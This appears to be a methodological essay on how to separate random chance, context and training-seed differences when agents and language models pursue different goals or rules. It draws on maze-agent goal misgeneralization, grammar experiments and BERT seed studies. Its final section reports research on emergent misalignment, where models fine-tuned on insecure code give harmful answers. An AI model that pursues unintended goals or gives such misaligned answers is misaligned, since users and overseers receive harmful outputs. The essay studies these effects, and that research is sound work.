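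Testing this agent on more random levels would not correct the mistake, because its results on two different levels agree half the time, just as a coin-tossing agent's do. When the same level is run twice, this agent always gives the same result both times, while a coin-tossing agent does so half the time. If the levels put the cheese 1 to 40 steps away, the agent that always takes near cheese would score 25% instead of 50%.

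### Reaching the cheese and choosing it

Mini and colleagues recorded whether the mouse reached the cheese, but a mouse that chose the cheese could still fail to reach it. Suppose the mouse always heads for the cheese but has a 2% chance at every step of turning away for good. It would reach cheese 5 steps away 90% of the time and cheese 30 steps away 55% of the time. Its goal would appear to depend on distance, although a longer path only gives it more chances to turn away by mistake.

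Grietzer and Turner recognized this problem. When they edited mazes by hand, they looked at the probability the network gave to the first move toward the cheese at the decision square. Lengthening the path without changing the straight-line distances reliably lowered that probability, so the number of steps does affect the choice itself.

Two destinations may also be too few to describe the network's goals. Turner and colleagues expected to find one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and at first dismissed episodes that fitted neither as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the network's goals are richer than any combination of the two. In some mazes, the mouse goes to neither place. The regression counts these episodes, like those that end in the corner, as failures to reach the cheese, and this may also cause wrong predictions.

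### Changing the network's activations

Distances in random mazes vary along with many other features, so a regression can't prove that the cheese's position causes the choice. Mini and colleagues came closer to proving this by changing activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. About halfway through, this network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids called channels. In eleven of the channels, the high values move around the grid as the cheese moves around the maze.

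They replaced the activations in these eleven channels with those from a different maze and checked whether the most likely move at the decision square changed. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The agent saw the same maze throughout, so much of the effect must come from the signal about the cheese's position. The 11% shows that the channels also carry some other information.

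When Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the path to the top-right corner. The mouse thus followed the false signal in some places and disregarded it in others, much as it does with real cheese. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more effectively than changing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

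In another experiment, they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the two sets of activations. Subtracting this difference during an episode made moves toward the cheese much less likely at the decision squares of 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the corner made moves toward the corner more likely, but subtracting it did not make them less likely. Subtracting the cheese difference and adding the corner difference at the same time produced both effects.

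One set of weights can therefore produce both behaviors, and changing signals inside the network makes one or the other more likely. This is causal evidence that the agent's behavior depends on context, but it doesn't limit the role of chance, because the changes shift probabilities and the program still samples a move from them.

### Where chance enters

Once the level is fixed, chance enters this maze only through the random draw of each move. Turner and colleagues found that this randomness "adds a lot of noise" to individual episodes, so they mapped the network's move probabilities at every square instead of relying on recordings.

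The network has no memory and computes its probabilities from the current picture alone, so it can't store a goal from one step to the next. But one randomly drawn move can still determine which goal the mouse reaches, because the move changes the picture. Suppose the odds at the decision square are even. One step toward the cheese might raise the probability of continuing that way to 95%, and one step toward the corner might do the same for the corner. An observer would see the mouse run straight to one goal, and would discover the even odds only by repeating the level.

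Agents with memory can carry the effect of an early draw much further. A language model that works as an agent receives everything it has written so far as part of its input. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of such agents on programming tasks. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the small differences then grew into different strategies. (Results varied even at temperature 0.)

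Memory carried over from one test can also affect the agent's choice in the next, and animals' choices can come in streaks for similar reasons. Repeats of a level are comparable only if each starts from the same state, with the agent's memory cleared.

### Always taking the likeliest move

If a program always takes the network's most probable move (greedy action), its behavior in a maze like this one does not depend on chance. Any remaining differences between levels come from context.

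If we assume for simplicity that one move at the decision square determines each episode's outcome, comparing an agent's sampled and greedy results helps show why it pursues different goals in different episodes.

| Probability of choosing the cheese | Cheese rate, sampled | Cheese rate, greedy | Do sampled repeats of a level agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% in every level | 60% | 100% | About half the time |
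| 100% in three levels out of five, 0% in the others | 60% | 60% | Always |
| 55% in three levels out of five, 45% in the others | 51% | 60% | About half the time |

If a split between goals disappears when the agent acts greedily, always taking its most probable action, as in the first row, the split came from chance. If it remains, the network favors different goals in different levels. Measuring how strongly it favors them requires either repeating each level with sampled actions or reading the action probabilities directly.

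Greedy action can also change what an agent is able to do. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared greedy and sampled moves on eight games from the ProcGen suite, including CoinRun but not the maze. In Miner, trained agents averaged 5.93 on new levels with sampled moves and 0.60 with greedy ones, below the 1.17 from purely random play. Greedy action lowered the CoinRun score from 5.72 to 3.57 but raised the score in FruitBot. One plausible explanation for the drops is that a greedy agent can repeat a failing sequence of moves forever, while a random draw would eventually break the loop. Greedy tests should therefore count stuck episodes separately.

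Duplicate outputs can also make a greedy program pick a less likely action. The maze network has 15 outputs for five distinct actions, with three outputs for each of two directions, one for each of the other two, and seven for standing still. If the network gives 20% to each of three outputs for one direction and 40% to the single output for another, the first direction is more likely, at 60% to 40%, but a greedy program that compares the raw outputs picks the second. A researcher should add up the duplicates first. Keshari found that doing so did not raise the greedy scores, so duplicates are probably not the main reason for the drops.

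Keshari also checked the published code of twelve ProcGen projects. Eleven of them test agents on new levels, and all eleven use sampled moves for agents of this type. Nine of those do so without an explicit setting where the test runs. Split results from such code may therefore include within-agent chance that nobody chose deliberately.

### Every agent on every level, more than once

A researcher can separate all the sources of a split by running every agent on every level and repeating each combination from an identical start. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) distinguished variation between training runs from variation between episodes of one trained agent. Repeating every level with each agent further divides the variation between episodes into variation between levels and variation between repeats of the same level.

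Let p_ij be the probability that agent i pursues the intended goal on level j. It can be written as

p_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + c_ij,

where μ is the overall average, a_i is how far agent i is from it across all levels, and b_j is how far level j is from it across all agents. The last term, c_ij, is whatever is peculiar to that agent on that level. The variance of a single result then has four parts:

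μ(1 − μ) = σ²(agent) + σ²(level) + σ²(agent-by-level) + σ²(repeat).

The agent part is the between-seed variance. The level part is context dependence that all agents share, and the agent-by-level part is context dependence that differs between agents. The repeat part is within-agent chance, which equals the average of p_ij(1 − p_ij). When the pooled rate is one half, the four parts add up to 0.25.

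| Population | Agent | Level | Agent-by-level | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the agents always take the cheese, half never do | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All agents take near cheese and never far cheese | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Each agent takes the cheese in its own arbitrary half of the levels | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| All agents choose by chance with even odds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| All agents take near cheese 90% of the time and far cheese 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |

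If the pooled rate is one half, a researcher can estimate the parts of the variance by counting how often pairs of results agree. Results from two different agents on the same level agree with probability 0.5 + 2σ²(level), and results from one agent on two different levels agree with probability 0.5 + 2σ²(agent). Results from two repeats by one agent on one level agree with probability 1 − 2σ²(repeat).

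Suppose these three rates are 70%, 60% and 90%. The level part is then 0.10, the agent part 0.05 and the repeat part 0.05, which leaves 0.05 of the 0.25 for the agent-by-level part. A study with 20 agents, 100 levels and two repeats would need 4,000 episodes, fewer than the 10,000 that Mini and colleagues ran with one agent.

If no agent plays the same level twice, the researcher can't measure the third rate and learns only that the last two parts add up to 0.10. The third and fourth populations in the table show why adding more agents or levels wouldn't help. In one, a coin toss during training permanently fixes each agent's choice on each level. In the other, the agent tosses a coin in every episode. If each agent plays each level once, the results in both populations are independent coin tosses. A second run would reproduce every result if training had fixed the choices, but only about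 half of them if the agents tossed a coin in every episode.

Other fields have long faced this limit. *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement* explains that in the standard analysis of people who each perform several tasks, the residual contains both the person-by-task effect and all other unexplained variation. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* describes a measure of how much attractiveness ratings reflect private taste. The measure requires people to rate every face twice, because one rating isn't enough to tell a rater's lasting fondness for a particular face from a passing whim.

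Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, had the same problem with 30,859 runs of language-model agents. Each run combined a task, a model and a scaffold (the software that lets a model act). Because few combinations were run more than once, they could not separate the effect specific to each combination from the remaining variation.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses repeated runs to divide the variation in one agent's results into variation between tasks and variation within tasks. Adding tasks improves the estimate of between-task variation, and adding repeats per task improves the estimate of within-task variation. However, results from only one agent cannot separate context dependence that all agents share from context dependence specific to that agent, because both contribute to the variation between tasks.

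Running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks can show whether its results depend on the task, on chance, or on both. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on 500 programming tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. They estimated that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If the task alone decided the outcome, all three figures would be the same. If the agent had the same odds on every task, it would solve 88% at least once and 0.5% every time. The estimates fall between these extremes, so both the task and chance affect this agent's results.

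A researcher could calculate the role of chance in the maze network's behavior without repeating any episodes. The network's output depends only on the current picture, and the largest maze has 25 × 25 squares, so the researcher can run the network once with the mouse on each open square. Multiplying the move probabilities forward, step by step up to the time limit, gives the exact probability p that the mouse reaches the cheese in that maze. Averaging p(1 − p) over many mazes gives the repeat part.

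## Language models trained on examples that fit two rules

Small language models allow a cleaner test than mazes of what happens when training fits more than one rule or goal. Researchers train the models on examples in which two grammar rules always give the same answer, just as two goals can earn the same reward throughout training. They then test each model on sentences for which the rules give different answers. These sentences serve as distinguishing levels, and a model's choice probability is the share of them on which it follows the intended rule.

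The usual task is to turn a statement into a yes/no question. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right with either of two rules. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "does" or "don't") to the front. The hierarchical rule, which real English follows, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," because the first auxiliary belongs to the clause about singing. The linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The first word of the model's output therefore shows which rule it used.

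However, a rule for forming sentences is not a goal. An agent with a goal can find another route when a wall blocks the first one, whereas these models only have to choose a word. The two rules also don't aim at different outcomes, since training rewards both for predicting the next word. The experiments can therefore show how models from separate training runs come to follow one rule or the other, but not whether agents come to have goals in the same way. But one-word answers do avoid the accidental contacts that made the maze results harder to interpret.

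### Fifty seeds for each mixture of data

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained models from 50 seeds on each of several mixtures of data. Half of the examples in each mixture were questions that fit both rules, and the other half were statements that the model only had to repeat. Repeating a statement requires neither rule, but the kind of statement influenced which rule the model used for questions.

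Some statements had a clause in the middle, between the subject and its verb, such as "who doesn't sing" after "the unicorn." Others had a clause at the end. None of the 50 random seeds produced a model that learned the hierarchical rule when no training statements had a clause in the middle, but most did when all of them had one. When the training data mixed the two kinds, the results differed between seeds. Replacing 1% of the middle-clause statements with the other kind made models much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule.

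Qin and colleagues saved a copy of each network, or checkpoint, every 2,000 steps during 300,000 steps of training. They measured each checkpoint's accuracy on the test sentences, counting only the hierarchical answer as correct. To measure a run's instability they used total variation, the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/T) Σ |A_t − A_(t−1)|,

where A_t is the accuracy at checkpoint t and T is the number of checkpoints. With 150 checkpoints, a run that rises once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of about 0.007. A run that jumps between 20% and 80% every time has a total variation of 0.6.

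In all five mixtures, every stable run ended with accuracy near 0% or 100%, so it applied one rule to almost every test sentence. The unstable runs swung between high and low accuracy during training, and many ended in the middle, using the hierarchical rule for some sentences but not others. All the runs answered ordinary questions perfectly, and their training loss (the error that training reduces) fell smoothly, so a developer watching only those two measures could not have detected the swings.

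### The horseshoe plot

Qin and colleagues plotted each run as a dot, with its instability on the horizontal axis and its final accuracy on the vertical. The stable runs are on the left, some at the top and some at the bottom. Less stable runs tend to have final accuracies closer to the middle, so a smooth curve through the dots looks like a horseshoe. The same shape appeared in a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense.

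This population has both fixed differences between models and mixed behavior within single models. Suppose that 15 of 50 runs end at 0%, 15 at 100% and 20 at 50%. The pooled rate is 50% and the between-seed variance is 0.15, almost the same as if half the models had a choice probability of 0.9 and half had 0.1. A researcher who fitted two groups to these results would overlook the 20 mixed models. Qin and colleagues note that their accuracies are clearly bimodal only if they exclude the unstable runs.

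Part of the horseshoe may come from the logistic function, which compresses very high and very low preference scores. Raising a model's score from 0 to 1 increases the probability of the hierarchical answer from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 5 to 6 increases the probability only from 99.3% to 99.8%. Runs whose scores fluctuate by the same amount would therefore look unstable in the middle of the probability scale and stable at its ends. Plotting the scores would show whether the settled runs' scores also change less, though this hardly matters to someone who only wants to know how a model will answer.

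In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models first on one language and then on English, to see whether evidence for the hierarchical rule in the first language carries over. On the main test, they report averages over seeds of 51% to 61%, which don't show how any single run chose.

### What one checkpoint can show

A test of one checkpoint measures only that checkpoint's preference, which may differ from the same run's preference a little earlier or later. Every run could, for example, spend half its time near 0% and half near 100%, switching at random moments. If a researcher stopped 100 such runs at the same step, about 50 checkpoints would follow each rule. The between-seed variance would be about 0.25, the maximum, and retesting the same checkpoints would give the same result. Yet no seed would have produced a lasting preference, and stopping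 a few thousand steps later would have put different runs in each group.

The variance between runs at a single training step is the sum of two parts, the variance of the runs' long-term averages and the average variance of each run around its own long-term average. Testing several checkpoints from every run separates these two parts. In Qin's stable runs, nearly all the variance comes from lasting differences between runs, while in the unstable runs much of it may be temporary.

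The result also depends on when the models are tested. On the original version of the question data, every run that Qin and colleagues plotted fell to 0% around the time its training loss leveled off. Some runs began to use the hierarchical rule only later, often with large swings. A researcher who tested the models early would have found that they all followed the linear rule and missed the later split.

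Developers therefore need to test the exact checkpoint they will deploy. The results remain valid while the network stays unchanged, but they may not apply after further training. Some of Qin's runs kept swinging even as the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, declined toward the end.

### Middling scores without random choice

A model can score between 0% and 100% because it alternates between the two rules or because it has learned neither. When Qin and colleagues removed the last 1% of middle-clause statements from a mixture, the models stopped learning either rule and scored about 25%, the score expected from picking at random among "do," "does," "don't" and "doesn't." Someone who assumed that every wrong answer came from the linear rule would conclude that these models followed it three-quarters of the time. Counting the linear rule's answers separately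 avoids this mistake, just as counting stuck episodes separately does in a maze.

Some models scored in the middle because they applied the hierarchical rule only to familiar sentences. In one experiment, all the statements in the training data had the same grammatical structure. The models applied the rule to test sentences with that structure or a similar one, but answered at random when the structure was very different. This context dependence occurred in stable runs and became rarer with more varied training data. Models trained on fewer than 5 sentence structures stabilized without adopting a general rule. Those trained on 5 to 20 were unstable, and those trained on 50 or more reliably adopted the hierarchical rule.

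A third rule can also produce a score near one half. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 models to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while the other also requires them to be properly nested. The test strings had equal numbers but were not properly nested, so a model following the counting rule would score 0% and one following the nesting rule would score 100%.

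Eighteen of the models scored about 55% because they accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise, and about 55% of the test strings happened to begin with a closing one. They had not mixed the two rules or guessed. Models that rejected strings at random 55% of the time would agree with each other on about half of the strings, but these 18 gave nearly identical answers. Comparing the models string by string therefore revealed a fixed rule that could not be seen in their scores. An ordinary test, on strings like those in training, could not have exposed this rule because the models did not use it on such strings, where it would have caused many errors.

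Li and colleagues conclude that rule-following is "a categorical phenomenon, not a continuum," but their parentheses models only partly support this. Of the 180 models with two or three layers, 28 scored at least 90%, about 20 scored below 10%, and about 130 fell in between. Some of that spread comes from differences in the number of layers and in other training settings, but some comes from the random seeds. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data moved the score by more than 90 percentage points.

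Li and colleagues' second population is closer to the case of retrained agents, because its 79 question-forming models differed essentially only in random seed. They checked whether each network had a part that gave extra weight to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model wrote the question, which they treated as a sign of the hierarchical rule. They did this using ordinary sentences, on which both rules agree. Based on the published rates, about 45 of the 59 models with this feature mostly used the hierarchical rule on test sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it.

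If all 79 models had the same odds of using each rule, no feature of a network could predict its choice. The feature that does predict it shows that models from different seeds differ in lasting ways connected to the rule they follow. This feature does not seem to cause the choice, since disabling it left the models' behavior almost unchanged.

### Peaks created by a cutoff

A test that only counts perfect answers can make a continuous range of ability look like two groups. Suppose a model must add long numbers and gets credit only if all 40 digits of the answer are right. With an error rate of 10% per digit, it will get 1.5% of the answers right. With an error rate of 1%, it will get 67% right, and with 0.1%, 96%.

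If the error rates of many such models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10,000 to 100%, about a third of the models will score below 10%, about a third will score above 90%, and the rest will be thinly spread in between. A histogram of the scores will therefore have two peaks, although the error rates have none.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained 200 models of each size, differing only in seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At several sizes, some models got most sums right and others got almost none. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. For each sum, they took the model's highest loss on any part of the answer, where a higher loss means the model gave the correct part less probability, and averaged these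 losses over all sums. The models still formed two clusters.

They found the same pattern in larger models. To avoid training many of these from scratch, they took Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion parameters, and gave random new weights to its last attention layer and its output layer. They trained 80 such copies on each mixture of news articles and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the data were multiple-choice questions, one cluster of models scored near 0% on a multiple-choice test and another scored 25% or more. The distribution of the models' losses on this test also had more than one peak (dip test, p < 0.001).

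The distribution of training loss across models had only one peak, so the two clusters were not simply generally good and generally bad runs. A measure with a cutoff, such as accuracy, can also hide groups. When only 5% of the data were multiple-choice questions, most models had near-zero accuracy, but their losses fell into separate clusters.

In both the addition and multiple-choice experiments, however, the peaks separate models that succeeded from models that failed. In the multiple-choice experiment, models in the low cluster did not give valid answers, while those in the high cluster did at least as well as guessing among four options. Different seeds can therefore produce distinct groups of models, but these groups had not learned different goals or rules that worked equally well in training.

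Zhao and colleagues also trained 80 question-forming models for each mixture and size, and in this task the peaks in their scores correspond to different rules. A model that scores 0% has learned the linear rule and applies it perfectly. When 90% of the statements had a clause in the middle, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer models trained on the same mixture had a single peak at about 70%, and few reached 100%.

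The smaller models were inconsistent and similar to one another. Doubling the number of layers made most models consistent, but they did not all follow the same rule. The pooled rate would not show this change if about 70% of the six-layer models followed the hierarchical rule. Testing small models may therefore give a wrong idea of the variation between seeds in larger ones.

Accuracy on question formation usually counts only the model's most likely word, so it has a cutoff too. A slight preference then looks like a fixed one, as it does when an agent acts greedily in a maze. Li and colleagues avoided this by averaging the probabilities instead. Their 79 models still appeared as two clusters on a map of the models' outputs, but the mapping method can exaggerate gaps, so the map is weaker evidence than a histogram of the probabilities would be.

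Zhao and colleagues again found more than one peak when they used the loss, and the dip test was significant. But unlike the preference score, which is symmetric between the two rules, loss removes the distortion at only one end of the scale. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hierarchical answer. With two possible answers, preference scores of −5 and −10 give losses of about 5 and 10, but scores of 5 and 10 give losses of 0.007 and 0.00005. Models that favor the hierarchical rule therefore have losses close to zero even when their preference scores differ widely.

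### One hundred copies of BERT

Differences between seeds also appear when nobody has designed the training data to fit two rules. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google had already trained on a large amount of text, and trained each to decide whether one sentence implies another. Their training differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that gives the answer.

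A model can do well on this task by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse." McCoy and colleagues tested the 100 models on ordinary examples and on a diagnostic set with many such pairs.

| Test examples | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean | Standard deviation |
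|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | Under 0.5 points |
| All pairs that break the shortcut | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Extra prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

Chance within each model cannot explain the spread in scores. If every model had the same 28% probability of getting a pair right, the standard deviation would be 4.5 points even on a test with only 100 pairs, but it was 12. On ordinary examples, two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. As in the maze and grammar experiments, the models differed most where training gave them the least guidance.

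The spread of scores looks more like a graded preference than like two groups with fixed rules. If every model had scored either 5% or 55%, with a mean of 28%, the standard deviation would have been 25 points. It was actually 12, so many models scored well inside that range. No model reliably avoided the shortcut, since even the best one got only 55% of the pairs right when guessing would get 50%.

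The results depended on the kind of sentence as well as the seed. Models that got nearly half of the pairs with "and" right failed on almost every passive pair. A developer who tested only passive sentences would have concluded that all 100 models used the same shortcut. Testing only pairs with swapped subjects and objects would have revealed large differences between the models.

### Barriers between trained networks

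The scores of the 100 BERT models look continuous, but their weights may still fall into groups. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* by blending the weights of pairs of these models. If A and B are the lists of weights of two networks, the blend αA + (1 − α)B moves in a straight line from B to A as α goes from 0 to 1. There is a barrier between two networks when their blends have a higher loss than either network.

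The barrier height is the largest value, over all α, of

L(αA + (1 − α)B) − [αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)],

where L is the loss on ordinary examples. The part in brackets is the loss that the blend would have if loss changed at a constant rate between the two networks.

This measure can miss a barrier in the middle of the path. Suppose the loss is 1.0 at both ends, 0.4 a quarter and three-quarters of the way along, and 0.8 at the midpoint. The barrier height is zero because the loss never rises above 1.0, even though it rises by 0.4 between the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the convexity gap, which is the greatest barrier height on any section of the path, or 0.4 in this example. A small gap means that two networks lie in the same basin, a region in which the loss has no substantial barriers between networks.

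A clustering algorithm that used the convexity gap as a distance divided the models into groups of 12 and 88. On pairs that break the word-overlap shortcut, the small group averaged 9.6% and the large one 30.1%. The small group seemed to treat sentences as unordered sets of words. The large group was more sensitive to grammar, but this led it to a different shortcut, treating any complete clause inside a sentence as implied by that sentence. On ordinary examples, the groups' averages differed by only half a percentage point.

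The two groups' scores overlapped. The best model in the small group scored about 16%, and if scores in the large group followed a normal distribution, about nine of its models would score below that. The published averages and standard deviations imply that group membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in scores. The rest is variation within the groups, mostly among the 88 models in the large group.

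Juneja and colleagues note that a model's behavior varies continuously with its position. Within the larger group, models close to the boundary with the small group behave somewhat more like the models in that group. Finding that the networks' weights form clusters therefore doesn't prove that their choice probabilities do too, because those probabilities can vary gradually.

A run can nevertheless stay in one basin as training continues. Juneja and colleagues also trained 100 BERT models to recognize questions with the same meaning and tracked them during training. Some models near the boundary of the smaller cluster moved toward the larger one, but models near the center of either cluster became more firmly part of it. Longer training would probably not have moved those central models to the other cluster. Qin's unstable runs behaved differently, but they started from random weights and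 trained for much longer.

Clearly separate clusters may also differ little in practice. On a diagnostic set of reordered questions, the two clusters of question-matching models had average scores of 0.436 and 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was more than twice the standard deviation within the larger cluster, so a model's cluster predicted its score well, but a difference of 0.012 would hardly affect anyone using the models.

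Juneja and colleagues found that curved paths with almost constant loss can connect two networks even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. The clusters largely disappeared when the researchers trained BERT's new final layer by itself before training the rest of the network. RoBERTa, a similar model with longer initial training, did better on the word-overlap pairs and had no clear clusters. A clustering algorithm still divided the RoBERTa models into two groups, but the gaps between the models showed no such division.

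## Which differences between training runs survive a retest

A network that scores above average on one test may really be better than networks from other seeds, or it may have been lucky with the test items. A split-half retest can distinguish the two. The researcher divides the items in half, picks the networks that did best on the first half, and checks whether they still score above average on the second. An advantage due only to luck would not carry over to the second half.

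Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, ran this retest on image classifiers that sort small pictures into ten categories. Jordan trained networks from different seeds for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs (passes through the training images), with 60,000 networks at each length. The networks trained for 0 epochs still had their random starting weights. Jordan tested every network on the same 10,000 images.

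After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42%, with 1.4 points between the best and the worst. Jordan tested whether a developer would benefit from training many networks and keeping the best, by comparing scores on the odd-numbered and even-numbered test images. The network with the highest score on the first set did no better than average on the second. The top quarter of networks on the first set beat the average by only 0.02 points on the second. If scores follow a normal distribution, their lead on the first set was about 0.26 points, so more than nine-tenths of it disappeared.

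After 4 epochs, by contrast, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other. The seed affected the accuracy of these partly trained networks, but longer training almost removed the effect.

The same retest works for goals if we replace each agent's accuracy with the rate at which it pursues the intended goal. Suppose agents' probabilities of pursuing that goal are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If each agent takes ten tests, split into two halves of five, the correlation between agents' rates on the two halves is 0.71. With 50 tests in each half, the correlation rises to 0.96. If all agents have the same probability, the correlation is zero however many tests they take.

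### Luck that training makes permanent

A trained classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so repeating Jordan's test would reproduce every score. The chance differences between the networks' scores came from training. On the difficult images, whether a network got one image right was almost independent of whether it got another right. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed by more than two percentage points from what independence would predict.

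Jordan used this independence to predict how much the scores should vary by luck. Let e_j be the share of networks that misclassify image j, and m the number of images. If errors are independent, the variance of the networks' error rates is

(1/m²) Σ e_j(1 − e_j).

After 64 epochs, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145%, and the observed value was 0.149%. To estimate how much the networks' true accuracy varies, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, Jordan subtracts the predicted variance from the observed one:

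σ̂² = m/(m − 1) · [observed variance − (1/m²) Σ e_j(1 − e_j)].

| Training length | Observed standard deviation | Predicted from independent errors | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 epochs | 0.56% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| 64 epochs | 0.149% | 0.145% | 0.033% |

The estimate equals the average covariance between errors on two different images. This covariance is positive when some networks are better overall, because a better network is less likely to get either image wrong. It is zero when networks differ only by luck on particular images.

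The simpler formula for chance variation, μ(1 − μ)/t, predicts a standard deviation of 0.23% here, which overstates the variance by a factor of about 2.5. It fits agents that each play a fresh set of levels, but these networks were all tested on the same images, some of which almost every network got right. An overdispersion test based on the simpler formula could therefore miss real differences. Jordan's formula avoids this problem by calculating chance variation separately for each image.

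Researchers could use this method for goals too. Suppose 20 agents each play the same 100 distinguishing levels once. Their rates of pursuing the intended goal have a variance of 0.0144, and the variance between agents on a single level averages 0.20. Luck accounts for about 0.20/100, or 0.002, of the variance in rates. The estimated between-seed variance is 0.0125, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. No agent has to repeat a level, but without repeats researchers can't tell whether the luck arises during training or anew in every episode.

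The observed spread in accuracy between runs is a poor measure of how much the runs really differ. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the observed standard deviation rose only from 0.148% to 0.168%, but the estimated variance of true accuracy rose fivefold.

Networks with the same overall accuracy can still make different errors. After 128 epochs, two networks from different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of test images. When Jordan used the same seed for both networks but multiplied one starting weight in one of them by 1.001, they disagreed almost as often, on 5.14%. A tiny change at the start of training can therefore lead to a different set of errors, much as rounding changed how often Feng's language models admitted failure.

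### Where real differences return

Jordan found two exceptions to the rule that seeds hardly affect true accuracy, one of which was unstable training. Jordan trained two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger model, BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so about 86% of the variance in test scores came from real differences in accuracy between runs. Training BERT-large several times and keeping the best copy is therefore worthwhile. For the smaller model, the top 15% of seeds on one set of examples beat the average by just 0.09 points on another.

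The other exception was test data unlike the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested each on five sets of images.

| Test images | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own test photographs | 0.034% |
| New photographs chosen to match ImageNet | 0.071% |
| Objects in unusual positions and settings (ObjectNet) | 0.179% |
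| Drawings and other artistic versions (ImageNet-R) | 0.181% |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 0.257% |

The networks were almost equally good at the task they had trained for, but their true accuracy on sketches varied far more. In a group of 50 networks, the best and worst would typically differ by more than one point on sketches.

Goal tests fall under this second exception because distinguishing levels separate two goals that training kept together. If the coin always stood beside the end wall in training, an agent's response to a coin elsewhere can depend on its starting weights and on other chance differences in training. Jordan points to a similar result that Cohen-Wang and colleagues derived for logistic regression. If a feature never appears in the training data, nothing in the data changes the weight on it, so the weight can keep its random starting value. That value matters only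 when the feature appears in a test.

This explains why retrained agents can have different goals even when their training scores match, but not how large the difference will be. The standard deviation on sketches was a quarter of a point, compared with 12 points for the BERT models that learned different rules. Some maze agents reached the line first in about 20% of tests, while others did so in about 80%. The BERT and maze experiments tested choices that training had left open, whereas a network that recognizes photographs of dogs has already learned much of what it needs to recognize a sketch of one.

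A difference can also survive a retest on similar items but disappear on other kinds. Accuracy on sketches explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on the artistic images, many of which also look like sketches, but almost none of the variance on ObjectNet. So if an agent prefers the coin in both halves of one set of levels, a researcher should still test it on another kind of level before calling this a general preference.

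### Two seeds of one language model

Language models usually sample each word at random, as maze agents sample their moves, so one model can answer the same question differently each time. The rate of harmful answers in a study therefore depends on the training seed, the prompts and which answers were sampled.

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Their model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they selected afterwards, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

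In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether training on insecure code made 12 open models less aligned. They trained copies of each model on insecure code and other copies on secure code, using two seeds. Each copy completed 240 sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The effect of insecure code is the average score after secure training minus the average after insecure training.

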